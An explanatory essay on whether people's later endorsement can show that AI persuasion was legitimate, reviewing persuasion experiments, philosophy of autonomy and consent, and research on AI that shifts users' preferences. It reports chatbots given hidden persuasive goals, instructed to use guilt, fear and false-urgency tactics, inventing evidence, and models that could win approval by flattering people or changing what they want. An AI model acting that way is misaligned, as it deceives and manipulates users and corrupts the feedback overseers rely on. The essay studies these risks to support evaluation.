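# Delayed reflection and follow-up surveys as a standard for judging AI persuasion

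## What AI persuasion studies measure and what they leave undecided

A persuasion evaluation is a study that measures how far an AI system changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions. Academic groups run these studies to learn how chatbots might affect elections, fundraising and public debate. AI developers run them too. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses them to test its Gemini models for capabilities that someone could misuse to cause severe harm. These experiments are good at establishing that a conversation changed someone's mind, but researchers have no agreed standard for judging whether it did so in an acceptable way.

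One proposal is to judge an AI's persuasion by whether the people whose minds it changed later stand by the change. Researchers would ask them days or months afterward, perhaps after showing them the opposing arguments or giving them time to discuss the subject with others. The idea is appealing largely because of a gap in the usual experiment.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used the usual design on a large scale, with 16,088 conversations about political attitudes. Each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on scales from 0 to 100. Software then paired the participant at random with an AI whose instructions were to argue for the stance, with a human persuader, or, in the control group, with a chatbot that talked about something neutral and non-political.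 The persuasive conversations had a median length of six exchanges and 14 minutes. Then the participant rated the stance again. The result is a subtraction:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the neutral chat

Researchers usually adjust the difference between the groups' average final scores for each person's starting score, which makes the estimate more precise, and report it in percentage points, each equal to one step on the 0–100 scale. If the persuasion group finishes at 58 on average and the control group at 46, the effect is 12 percentage points.

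The control group is needed because people's ratings can change even when no one tries to persuade them. They may misread the question the first time, feel differently after 15 minutes of typing, or give an extreme answer once and a milder one later. Random assignment makes these changes similar across groups on average, so the difference between groups reflects the effect of the persuasive conversation plus some chance error. By this measure, the AI moved people about 13 points, elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3, and ordinary online recruits moved them 4.7. These averages can hide considerable variation between people. Among those who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

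The meaning of a measured effect depends on the comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also compared conversation with a fixed AI-written message, and found that talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than reading its text. Other studies measure actions instead of ratings. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, counted signatures on real petitions after instructing their AI to get people to sign without revealing that aim. Counting signatures does not measure whether the signers knew of it.

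### Two people, ten points each

In a hypothetical case, Ruth and Daniel both rate a proposal for 20 mph speed limits in towns at 40 out of 100. Ruth's chatbot correctly reports casualty figures from a published evaluation. Daniel's chatbot describes, just as confidently, a successful trial in a town that never held one. Both then rate the proposal at 50, so the change in their ratings doesn't show which of them was misinformed.

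Ruth and Daniel each appear in the data as a row with a change of +10, and the data would be the same if they had swapped conversations. A larger sample doesn't help, because a study of a thousand people like Ruth would report the same effect as a study of a thousand people like Daniel. The extra participants would only make the estimate of its size more precise.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the persuaders' messages through an automated fact-checker and found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to participants' feeling that their partner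 had "lied or made things up".

### Persuasion and manipulation

Most people would call what happened to Daniel manipulation, and El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) try to explain why in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Other definitions of manipulation differ, and some require the influence to be hidden, but many share the core idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning.

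The account is "mechanism-based" because it classifies influence by how it works. El-Sayed and colleagues list building trust and rapport, seeming human, personalising the message, deceiving, applying pressure through threats or gaslighting, and changing how a choice is presented, for instance by cherry-picking what the person sees. Some of these are harmless in themselves. For example, fitting a sound argument to someone's circumstances can be part of arguing well.

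This leads them to separate process harm, which lies in the manipulation itself regardless of its result, from outcome harm, which lies in what the person ends up believing or doing. Honest arguments for a healthier diet can lead someone into an eating disorder, which is outcome harm without process harm. And 20 mph limits may be an excellent policy, in which case Daniel has suffered process harm but no outcome harm.

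The distinction is clear enough in theory but, as El-Sayed and colleagues write, "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that researchers still disagreed about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### Measuring the cues and the effect separately

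DeepMind researchers then tried to study the distinction experimentally. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, personal investment and health supplements. Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with the model for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, reading short arguments on flip cards. They also made small decisions that appeared to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus.

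The model always had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side. In one version, the researchers also instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics, while in the other they told it only to pursue the goal and forbade it to deceive or invent misinformation. They measured "efficacy" as how many more people changed their beliefs or took the action than in the flip-card group. They measured "propensity" as the share of the model's responses that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the person's surroundings, sowing doubt about their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. A second language model counted these responses, for the policy conversations only.

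The table gives the share of people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, among those who initially disagreed with the position they heard argued. The percentages follow from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Subject | Flip cards | Model with hidden goal only | Model with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
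| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its responses contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the share of people who changed sides, shown in the policy row, was not significantly different. Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often where the model maligned a group or sowed doubt about their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests, and a model may well appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

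The amount of persuasion doesn't show how much manipulation took place. Knowing this is an advance on having a single effect size, but it does not settle who was legitimately persuaded. For example, 46% of people changed sides on policy after talking with the model that had only a hidden goal. More than nine in ten of that model's responses contained none of the eight cues, but it was arguing for one side without people knowing. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because it mixes legitimate and manipulative influence. The comparison group has the same problem, since its flip cards were also slanted and, in the policy studies, were falsely labeled as summaries of top Google results.

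The list of cues also omits plain false statements of fact, even though El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresentation as manipulation. Daniel's chatbot could therefore score zero after calmly describing a trial that never happened.

The counts also depend on how reliably sentences can be labeled. The automated judge matched expert professors' labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters' labels only 57% of the time on a set of harder passages. In a small check on the hard cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between experts and lay raters was slightly below zero. If people cannot agree on whether a sentence appeals to guilt, a count of such sentences is a weak basis for judging anyone's change of mind.

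The gap matters under Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The ban applies only where these techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An experiment with a control group can show that people decided differently than they would have done, but the ratings alone cannot show that anything impaired their ability to decide.

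### Candidates for a reference point

What these studies lack is a reference point, a standard by which to judge a measured change legitimate or not. Three candidates recur.

The most obvious test is whether the claims are accurate. It immediately separates Ruth from Daniel, and a persuader cannot easily charm a fact-checker. But it reveals little about how the persuader selected those claims. Two advocates can each tell only the truth and still pull the same listener in opposite directions. The number of claims may also be a problem, even if all of them are true. The AI in the contest with debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in replies averaging 294 words, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that so many claims leave people unable to work out what matters most.

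A second candidate standard is the quality of the persuasion process, which cue-counting is meant to measure. This standard is closest to the usual meaning of manipulation, and it can be applied to a transcript without waiting for later outcomes. Its weakness, as the hard cases showed, is that the judgement depends heavily on who makes it.

The remaining candidate for a standard is the person's own later verdict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* hints at this standard when it describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Philosophers have argued at greater length for giving that endorsement authority. But Daniel may endorse his new belief wholeheartedly if nobody ever tells him the trial was made up.

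People who favour one of these sometimes call it the "ground truth", a machine learning term for labels that researchers trust enough to score everything else against. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably use the experts' labels this way to check their automated judge, but those labels are ground truth only about whether a passage contains a cue. Ground truth about legitimacy is much harder to establish. A measure of it would have to give different results for Ruth and Daniel, since a standard that fails on undisputed cases is no use for disputed ones. (Checking a measure against cases already known to differ is called a known-groups test.) It would also have to give roughly the same result when repeated, and be something the persuader can't manipulate. A chatbot that flatters people into a belief, and into feeling good about how they came to hold it, would pass a test of approval because its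 flattery had produced the approval.

Researchers would also need a reason to think that the measure tracks legitimacy itself and not just something correlated with it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) faces this problem with a different measure, the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and discussion. The paper acknowledges that an AI might sometimes influence people for the better in a direction the poll did not take, and that marking the model down for this would be a mistake. It is hard to call a measure ground truth if the model being judged can do better than it, though it may still be a very useful benchmark.

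### What a later survey can record

What researchers ask partly determines whether a later verdict can meet these demands. A follow-up survey of the same participants can record three things, which may conflict.

A follow-up survey can record whether a change in attitude lasts by asking the original question again at a later date. If Daniel moved from 40 to 50, for example, it can record whether he is still at 50 a month later or back at 40. Hackenburg and colleagues collected this kind of data when they contacted their participants again in September 2026 and took the same attitude ratings as before. But whether a belief lasts doesn't establish whether it is sound, since people can hold a false belief for years or lose a sound one because they forgot the figures.

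A follow-up survey can record whether the change in opinion survives a challenge. Before asking again, researchers might present the best case against 20 mph limits, or reveal that the trial in Daniel's conversation never took place. A belief that rested on the made-up trial should then weaken, while Ruth's has other support. Some people will keep their new view anyway, out of stubbornness or because they have since found better reasons, and researchers can't tell which from the rating alone.

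A follow-up survey can also record whether the person approves. This needs a new question, and its wording matters because the person might approve of the belief, of having changed their mind, or of the way the chatbot changed it. Once Daniel knows about the trial, he might still support the speed limit on other grounds but object to how the chatbot persuaded him.

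## When later approval can justify an earlier influence

People can hold a new belief, be glad they changed their mind, and accept how a chatbot changed it, but any of these can be true without the others. Suppose Daniel learns that the trial never took place and is annoyed enough to look for real evidence. He finds the casualty figures that Ruth's chatbot had quoted and decides that 20 mph limits are a good idea after all. He is glad he changed his mind, since he would never have looked into it otherwise, but he still thinks the chatbot should not have misled him.

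Other combinations are possible too. Ruth might hear a good argument about bus delays and go back to her old view, but have no complaint about the chatbot, which gave her accurate figures. Daniel might keep his new belief but wish he had never acquired it, because he now argues about it every Sunday with a brother who drives a delivery van. A survey that asks only whether people "stand by" their change of mind would mix these answers together.

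Philosophers debating whether people can consent to something after the event have distinguished welcoming a result from accepting what someone did to bring it about. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a prankster who throws a stranger's bag into a river, not knowing that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad about the outcome and still have every right to demand compensation. People can also consent without being glad. Chwang gave a graduate student permission, after the fact, to cite an unpublished draft because he didn't mind, though he had no desire for the citation. On this account, consenting afterwards means giving up one's complaint. So "Do you have any complaint about how the chatbot tried to persuade you?" is a better question about the persuader than "Are you glad you changed your mind?", whose answer partly depends on luck.

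### Why a person's own approval might count

Parents, teachers, friends and newspapers shape everyone's opinions, so if only uninfluenced beliefs counted as a person's own, nobody would have any of their own. Many philosophers of autonomy have therefore judged whether a belief or desire is a person's own by that person's attitude towards it.

Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. Two addicts may crave the same drug equally, but one hates the craving and the other is content to have it. Frankfurt held that the contented addict's craving, however he came to have it, is his own in a way the other's is not, because he identifies with it. This view gives a persuaded person a great deal of authority, because a new conviction is as much theirs as an old one once they endorse it.

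The idea is harder to apply to beliefs. An addict can want a drug and wish not to want it, but someone who believes that 20 mph limits save lives can hardly disown that belief while still thinking it true. Most people asked whether they endorse their beliefs will say yes, so the question adds little to the original rating.

Gerald Dworkin put conditions on the reflection. *Autonomy and Paternalism* (Phipps-Morgan, 2012), an undergraduate thesis that adopts his view, retells his example of Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens without drowning. Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore whatever he shouts while the song lasts. They respect him by disobeying his later order, since it expresses a desire he had already considered and rejected. The earlier verdict has authority in this case, so a verdict doesn't gain special standing just by coming later. Dworkin also required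 procedural independence, meaning that the person must reach the verdict without hypnosis, manipulation or anything else that subverts their reflection.

John Christman argued that an attitude is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after learning how it arose and thinking it over critically. Alienation is stronger than mild regret and involves wanting to be rid of the attitude. The requirement is negative, like Chwang's "not minding", and hypothetical, since people rarely investigate where their opinions came from. Christman also wanted the person's verdict to hold across a variety of conditions and be free of distorting influences, so someone who accepts their belief's history only when tired or eager to please would not pass.

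Bernard Williams proposed a related test, which he called the critical theory test, for beliefs that the powerful teach to the less powerful. The test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. In his example, the less powerful members of a society believe that its social order is just, then realize they believe this only because the powerful taught it to them. They also see that their teachers' authority comes from the order itself, so that authority can't show that the order is just. And because their teachers benefit from the order, they can explain their teachers' belief without supposing that it is true. Unless they have another reason to think the order is just, they have no reason to keep the belief.

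This doesn't condemn everything people learn from someone with power over them. Schoolchildren are compelled to learn arithmetic, but they can recognize the compulsion and still believe what they learned. Teachers would have little reason to teach arithmetic if it were false, and the lessons show pupils how to check the answers. So Williams avoids the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. On his view, the origin matters when it turns out to have been the only support for the belief.

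Suppose Ruth and Daniel both learn that someone instructed their chatbots to argue for 20 mph limits, and that the chatbots would have argued against the limits just as fluently if instructed to. The chatbots' apparent conviction is then worthless as evidence. Ruth can still look up the casualty figures, but Daniel was relying on a trial that never happened. Williams's test therefore separates their cases, as any reference point must, without anyone having to count appeals to guilt or fear.

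People's later approval can justify an earlier influence only if they understand what happened. Williams saw that this condition is difficult because people who judge the origin of a belief by everything they currently believe will nearly always keep it, but if they judge it from entirely outside their own outlook, the verdict is no longer really theirs. He therefore pictured people starting from their present beliefs and criticising them step by step. A survey that gives a two-sentence explanation and then a rating scale allows little of that criticism, and experiments on self-knowledge give reason to doubt that people can tell what influenced them.

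### The influence can produce the approval

The main objection to relying on later approval is that it may be circular, because the approval may show only that the influence worked. For example, a chatbot could flatter people into approving of its flattery.

Philosophers met this problem in arguments about paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. Chwang recounts that Gerald Dworkin described parents who restrict a child as wagering that the child will later see the wisdom of it. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a general theory on actual consent. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter requires that the person explicitly consent beforehand, explicitly consent afterwards, or be disposed to consent afterwards, either on request or on receiving a relevant piece of information. Carter was writing about coercion,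 which needs more justification than conversation does, but a chatbot with a hidden aim also does something to people that they haven't agreed to.

Carter added a restriction because parents help shape the adult who later thanks them. As Phipps-Morgan reports it, later consent doesn't count if the interference itself caused it, for instance by brainwashing the person, distorting their desires or beliefs, or withholding relevant information.

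Carter's rule is hard to apply to persuasion, because persuasion changes beliefs and people then judge it partly with those changed beliefs. A strict reading would disqualify much of the approval that a persuaded person could give. A looser reading would disqualify only approval with a distorting cause, but researchers would then need to know already which causes distort, which is close to the question they hoped to use later approval to answer.

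Chwang thinks the problem is less damaging than it looks, because prior consent has it too. A brainwasher can make someone agree in advance, but nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. Where brainwashing has reversed someone's opinion, Chwang gives more weight to the earlier one. Children who grow up in a cult never had an earlier opinion, so for them he distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate causes. Brainwashing, unlike ordinary education, bypasses a person's rational faculties, though he leaves the exact boundary for others to work out. Many conversations with chatbots also involve people with no earlier opinion, since few have a settled view on insulation subsidies before someone raises the subject.

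Alfred Mele's example of two professors shows why more searching questions may not help. Ann works tirelessly at philosophy because she values it above almost everything else, and she developed her values herself over many years. Beth is equally talented but cares about other things, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. When Beth reflects on these values, she embraces them, as Ann does. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous with respect to her values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

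No survey of their present attitudes could distinguish Ann from Beth. Telling Beth about the brainwashing might not help either, since someone who now loves philosophy above all may well be grateful for it. Christman could reply that the brainwashing has distorted Beth's reflection, but then the judgement depends on what the brainwashers did rather than on her approval.

Beth is an extreme case. After a single conversation with a chatbot about speed limits, people still have almost all their other beliefs, their friends and their habits of suspicion, any of which may later lead them to doubt what it told them. The circularity should be much worse for a companion chatbot that someone talks to every day for a year, because it has time to change the standards by which they judge it.

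Later approval is weaker evidence of honest persuasion than later disapproval is of manipulation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people approve after honest persuasion and 80% approve after manipulation. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a person's approval lowers the probability of manipulation only from 50% to 47%. Disapproval raises it to 67%, because it is twice as common after manipulation (20% against 10%). People may disapprove for unrelated reasons, such as a dislike of AI, but disapproval from someone the chatbot persuaded still deserves more weight than approval.

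### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

The same problem arises for nudges, which steer people's choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in 2008 that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objected that Thaler and Sunstein switched between two readings of this phrase. If it refers to people who admit to a self-control problem, it is meaningful but covers far fewer nudges than they had in mind. The broader reading covers more nudges but no longer works as a rejection of paternalism.

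Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that many cases are easy. For example, a man with heart disease who wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets is glad when his doctor texts him a reminder. The hard cases are those where the nudge creates the preference. If Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover, she prefers it to the alternatives, but if she is automatically enrolled in an expensive, comprehensive plan, she prefers that one. Thomas, who is seriously ill, agrees to an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it.

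Sunstein accepts that Mary and Thomas will think themselves better off whichever way the nudge pushes them. The criterion still rules out nudges whose results people dislike, but it can't determine which of two results is better if people would like both equally. In those cases, he looks directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, is harsher about consent-based defences of paternalism towards people who are choosing voluntarily. He argues that almost all of them are incoherent or lack moral force, and that the rest ultimately depend on whether the interference benefits the person.

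An experiment could reproduce Mary's situation by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that argues for a policy or one that argues against it. If both groups later approve of their opposite changes in belief at the same rate, their approval can't show which belief is better. It might still be reasonable for both groups to accept how their chatbot argued, since honest advocates can disagree. This is another reason to ask about the belief and the method separately.

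In a published reply, Sugden doubts that the approval would last. He thinks people's preferences often depend on context, and that a nudge changes the context without giving them a settled new preference. Thomas agrees to the operation when his doctor frames it one way. Shortly before the operation, he might read a medical website that uses the opposite framing and wish he had refused. His own judgement can't settle the matter, because it differs between the two contexts. One could appeal to latent preferences, those a fully informed person would reveal without psychological errors, but Sugden considers these psychologically ungrounded.

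If Sunstein is right about Thomas, participants in a follow-up survey might approve of the persuasion whichever view it led them to. Their answers could also depend on how the survey frames the question, if Sugden is right. Researchers could test for framing effects by reminding half the participants of the policy's benefits and the other half of its costs before asking for their verdicts. They should trust the verdicts more if the two halves give similar answers.

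The wording of the question also matters. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had an issue of self-control. Sugden pointed out that the question began by telling them that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He suggested looking at whether people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that let customers lock themselves out, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week. A similar measure for AI persuasion would be whether people choose to use the same chatbot again once they know its instructions.

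### Beliefs about facts and changes in values

Researchers can judge part of Daniel's case without his approval, by checking whether a town held the trial. When a person's earlier and later views of a fact differ, both can be checked against the evidence. The later view often deserves more trust, but only because the person has learned something. If Daniel learns nothing relevant over a month, his later view deserves no more trust than his earlier one.

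Agreement on the facts may not settle whether a change in someone's values was an improvement. Suppose a chatbot, without saying anything false, leads someone to care more about children being able to play in the street than about getting to work quickly. The earlier self would call the new priority sentimental, while the later self finds the old one callous, even if they agree on every traffic statistic.

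L. A. Paul has written about experiences that change people in this way, such as becoming a parent. Before having a child, people can't fully know what it will be like, and having one may change what they care about. Parents can report that they are happy with the result, but they judge it by values that parenthood has shaped. Their happiness therefore doesn't fully answer the earlier question of whether to have a child.

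Richard Pettigrew treats such choices rather like group decisions, in which a person's past, present and future selves each have a say. In a simplified version with two selves:

overall value = w × earlier self's rating + (1 − w) × later self's rating

If the earlier self rates a change at −10 with weight w, and the later self rates it at +20 with weight 1 − w, the weighted total is positive whenever w is below two-thirds. Surveys before and after the change can supply the two ratings, but not w. Relying on later approval alone sets w to zero, which is a substantial moral choice that is easy to make without noticing.

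Most policy attitudes mix factual beliefs and values. Someone's rating of 20 mph limits depends on how many injuries they think the limits prevent and on how much a slower journey matters to them. It makes sense to check the factual claims directly, and to use the participant's later verdict only to judge changes in values and how the persuader behaved.

### An AI that can change its own scores

The disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves becomes more serious when developers train an AI on people's judgements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this disagreement mathematically. The paper starts with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI's actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions,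 with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R(θ), and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The AI can therefore raise its score either by doing what the person wants or by changing what they want.

In their example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but he scores it at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Inaction counts as zero. If the AI exposes him at three steps in a row, the total depends on whether his initial or later scores are used.

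| Whose judgement counts | Three steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is when each step begins | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

Judging an AI by later approval alone means using the bottom row, an approach Carroll and colleagues call "final reward". They see its appeal, since people often refine their judgements over time. But it ignores Bob's initial objection and gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence him. Final reward makes the influence worthwhile after one step, while scoring each step as it happens makes it worthwhile only from the third.

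They see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Without precautions, a model may learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information. Running one follow-up survey doesn't create that incentive, but repeatedly picking whichever model gets the best later verdicts does, even if nobody trains the model on those verdicts directly.

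Relying only on the earlier self's judgment isn't safe either. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot maximises the score Charlie would give at the start, it may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

Another option is to judge the AI by the preferences people would have had without it, which a control group could roughly estimate. Researchers could describe the persuasive conversation to people who never took part in it and ask whether they would accept a chatbot treating them that way. Their answers would be independent of the persuader, which is an advantage over asking Daniel. But they might be less informed than those of people who had learned something from the conversation. Carroll and colleagues also warn that this approach gives up the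 chance for the AI to improve people's judgement beyond what would have happened without it.

The most cautious requirement in the paper is "unambiguous desirability". It holds when every reward function the person could come to have rates the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction. Writing EU(θ, policy) for the total that a person in state θ would expect to award, the condition is:

EU(θ, AI's policy) ≥ EU(θ, inaction), for every reachable θ

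In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his initial self objects to any exposure. Researchers can't survey every self that someone might become, but they can survey people before the conversation as well as after. If people say beforehand that they would accept a chatbot openly arguing one side with accurate claims, and say afterwards that they accept what it did, their approval is much harder to dismiss as a product of the influence. Approval that follows an earlier objection needs other support.

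Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable in a different story. For example, someone might dislike a difficult course at first and later be grateful for it, with the same scores as Bob. The scores alone don't show whether a good teacher or a manipulator influenced the person. They also don't show whether the person has learned something false, because θ combines beliefs with values.

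### What each account would require of a survey

Few of these arguments were written with surveys in mind, but each has implications for them. In the table, "disclosure" means telling people how the persuader tried to influence them, and "information" means facts and arguments about the subject itself.

| Author | Disclosure | Information | Time | Independence from the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
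| Frankfurt | None | None | No set delay | None, since the attitude's origin is irrelevant |
| Gerald Dworkin | Enough to reveal manipulation | Enough for critical reflection | Time to reflect, with no set delay | Reflection free of manipulation |
| Christman | An adequate account of how the attitude arose | Enough to assess that history | A verdict that holds across varied conditions | No influence that distorts reflection |
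| Williams | How the belief arose and whose interests it serves | A way to check the belief | Long enough for step-by-step criticism | Support beyond the persuader's authority |
| Mele | The full history, for researchers to judge | Not enough by itself | Delay alone cannot repair the history | An influence that did not bypass the person's control of their own mind |
| Carter | Any relevant facts about the interference | All relevant facts | Consent before or after, with no set delay | Consent that the interference did not cause |
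| Chwang | Enough to know what they are accepting | Enough for a calm, informed verdict | Earlier and later verdicts, with the better-formed one counting for more | A legitimate cause for the consent |
| Sunstein | No general rule | In hard cases, evidence from informed choosers | Before and after, where a prior preference exists | In hard cases, evidence from active choosers or about welfare |
| Sugden | No specific rule | More than one framing | More than one context | No reliance on the persuader's framing alone |
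| Paul | No specific rule | As much as possible, though description has limits | Verdicts from both sides of the change | The later self is not a neutral judge |
| Pettigrew | No specific rule | No specific rule | Earlier and later verdicts, with explicit weights | No specific rule |
| Carroll and colleagues | No specific rule | No specific rule | For the strictest standard, every state the person could reach | Comparison with what would happen without the AI |

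A standard based on later approval doesn't by itself specify whether to wait a week or a year. Waiting is useful if it gives people a chance to calm down, encounter other views or notice consequences, but those things can happen quickly or not at all. Researchers therefore need to record what people learned between the conversation and the follow-up, as well as how many days passed.

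## Follow-up surveys and how long changed beliefs last

The easiest follow-up survey repeats the original question, so participants don't have to work out what changed their minds or judge whether the chatbot treated them fairly. The main follow-ups of AI persuasion have used this kind of survey, so they provide much more evidence about how long changes in belief last than about whether people approve of those changes.

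How long a changed belief lasts might also be evidence of how it was changed. If the effects of tricks wore off while good reasons stayed with people, researchers could wait to see which changes lasted instead of asking awkward questions about approval.

### The retention share

Researchers can express durability as a fraction:

retention share = delayed effect ÷ immediate effect

The immediate effect is the gap between the persuaded group and the control group right after the conversation, and the delayed effect is the same gap weeks or months later. Researchers should measure both effects in the same people. If easily persuaded people were more likely to answer the second survey, comparing their later ratings with everyone's earlier ratings would make the change look more durable than it was.

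Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest of these follow-ups. In September 2026 they invited back everyone who had talked with an AI, a human persuader or the neutral chatbot. In the experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, rated the policies again. They did so five to ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten.

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Delayed effect | 95% confidence interval for the delayed effect | Retention share |
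|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The AI's interval lies just above zero, so a small part of its effect probably lasted. The human persuaders' interval includes zero, so their effect may have disappeared. The AI's lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

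The shares are too uncertain to conclude that changes produced by AI last nearly three times as long. Dividing the ends of each interval by the immediate effect gives a rough range of 3% to 26% for the AI and −15% to 26% for the humans. The AI's initial effect was also larger, so the same rate of fading would have left more of it to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't preregistered the follow-up, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to its analysis in advance.

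The follow-up found no lasting effect on donations. In the original experiment, participants talked about Save the Children with either an AI or a professional fundraiser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again. Neither effect was still detectable, and the difference between the AI and the fundraisers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

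A high retention share can be as uncertain as a low one. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people, in which the treated group talked with an AI that encouraged them to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The effect on their humility scores was 0.187 immediately and 0.187 two weeks later, and the paper gives a "retention ratio" of 1.02. But the interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by about half.

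### What the follow-ups found

The most durable large effect comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more in this group than in the control group, where GPT-4 Turbo discussed subjects such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. A statistical comparison of ratings over time showed a change of only 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the follow-up two months later, so the retention share was close to 100%. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7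 points.

Political opinions have proved less stable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a follow-up survey of British adults one month after they discussed political issues with GPT-4o. By then, 36% of the initial change in opinion remained from one set of conversations and 42% from another.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, surveyed participants again after five weeks. One group had talked with a chatbot that argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Another had watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford to go. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 and the video's fell from 0.349 to 0.196, so about 57% of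 the chatbot's effect and 56% of the video's remained.

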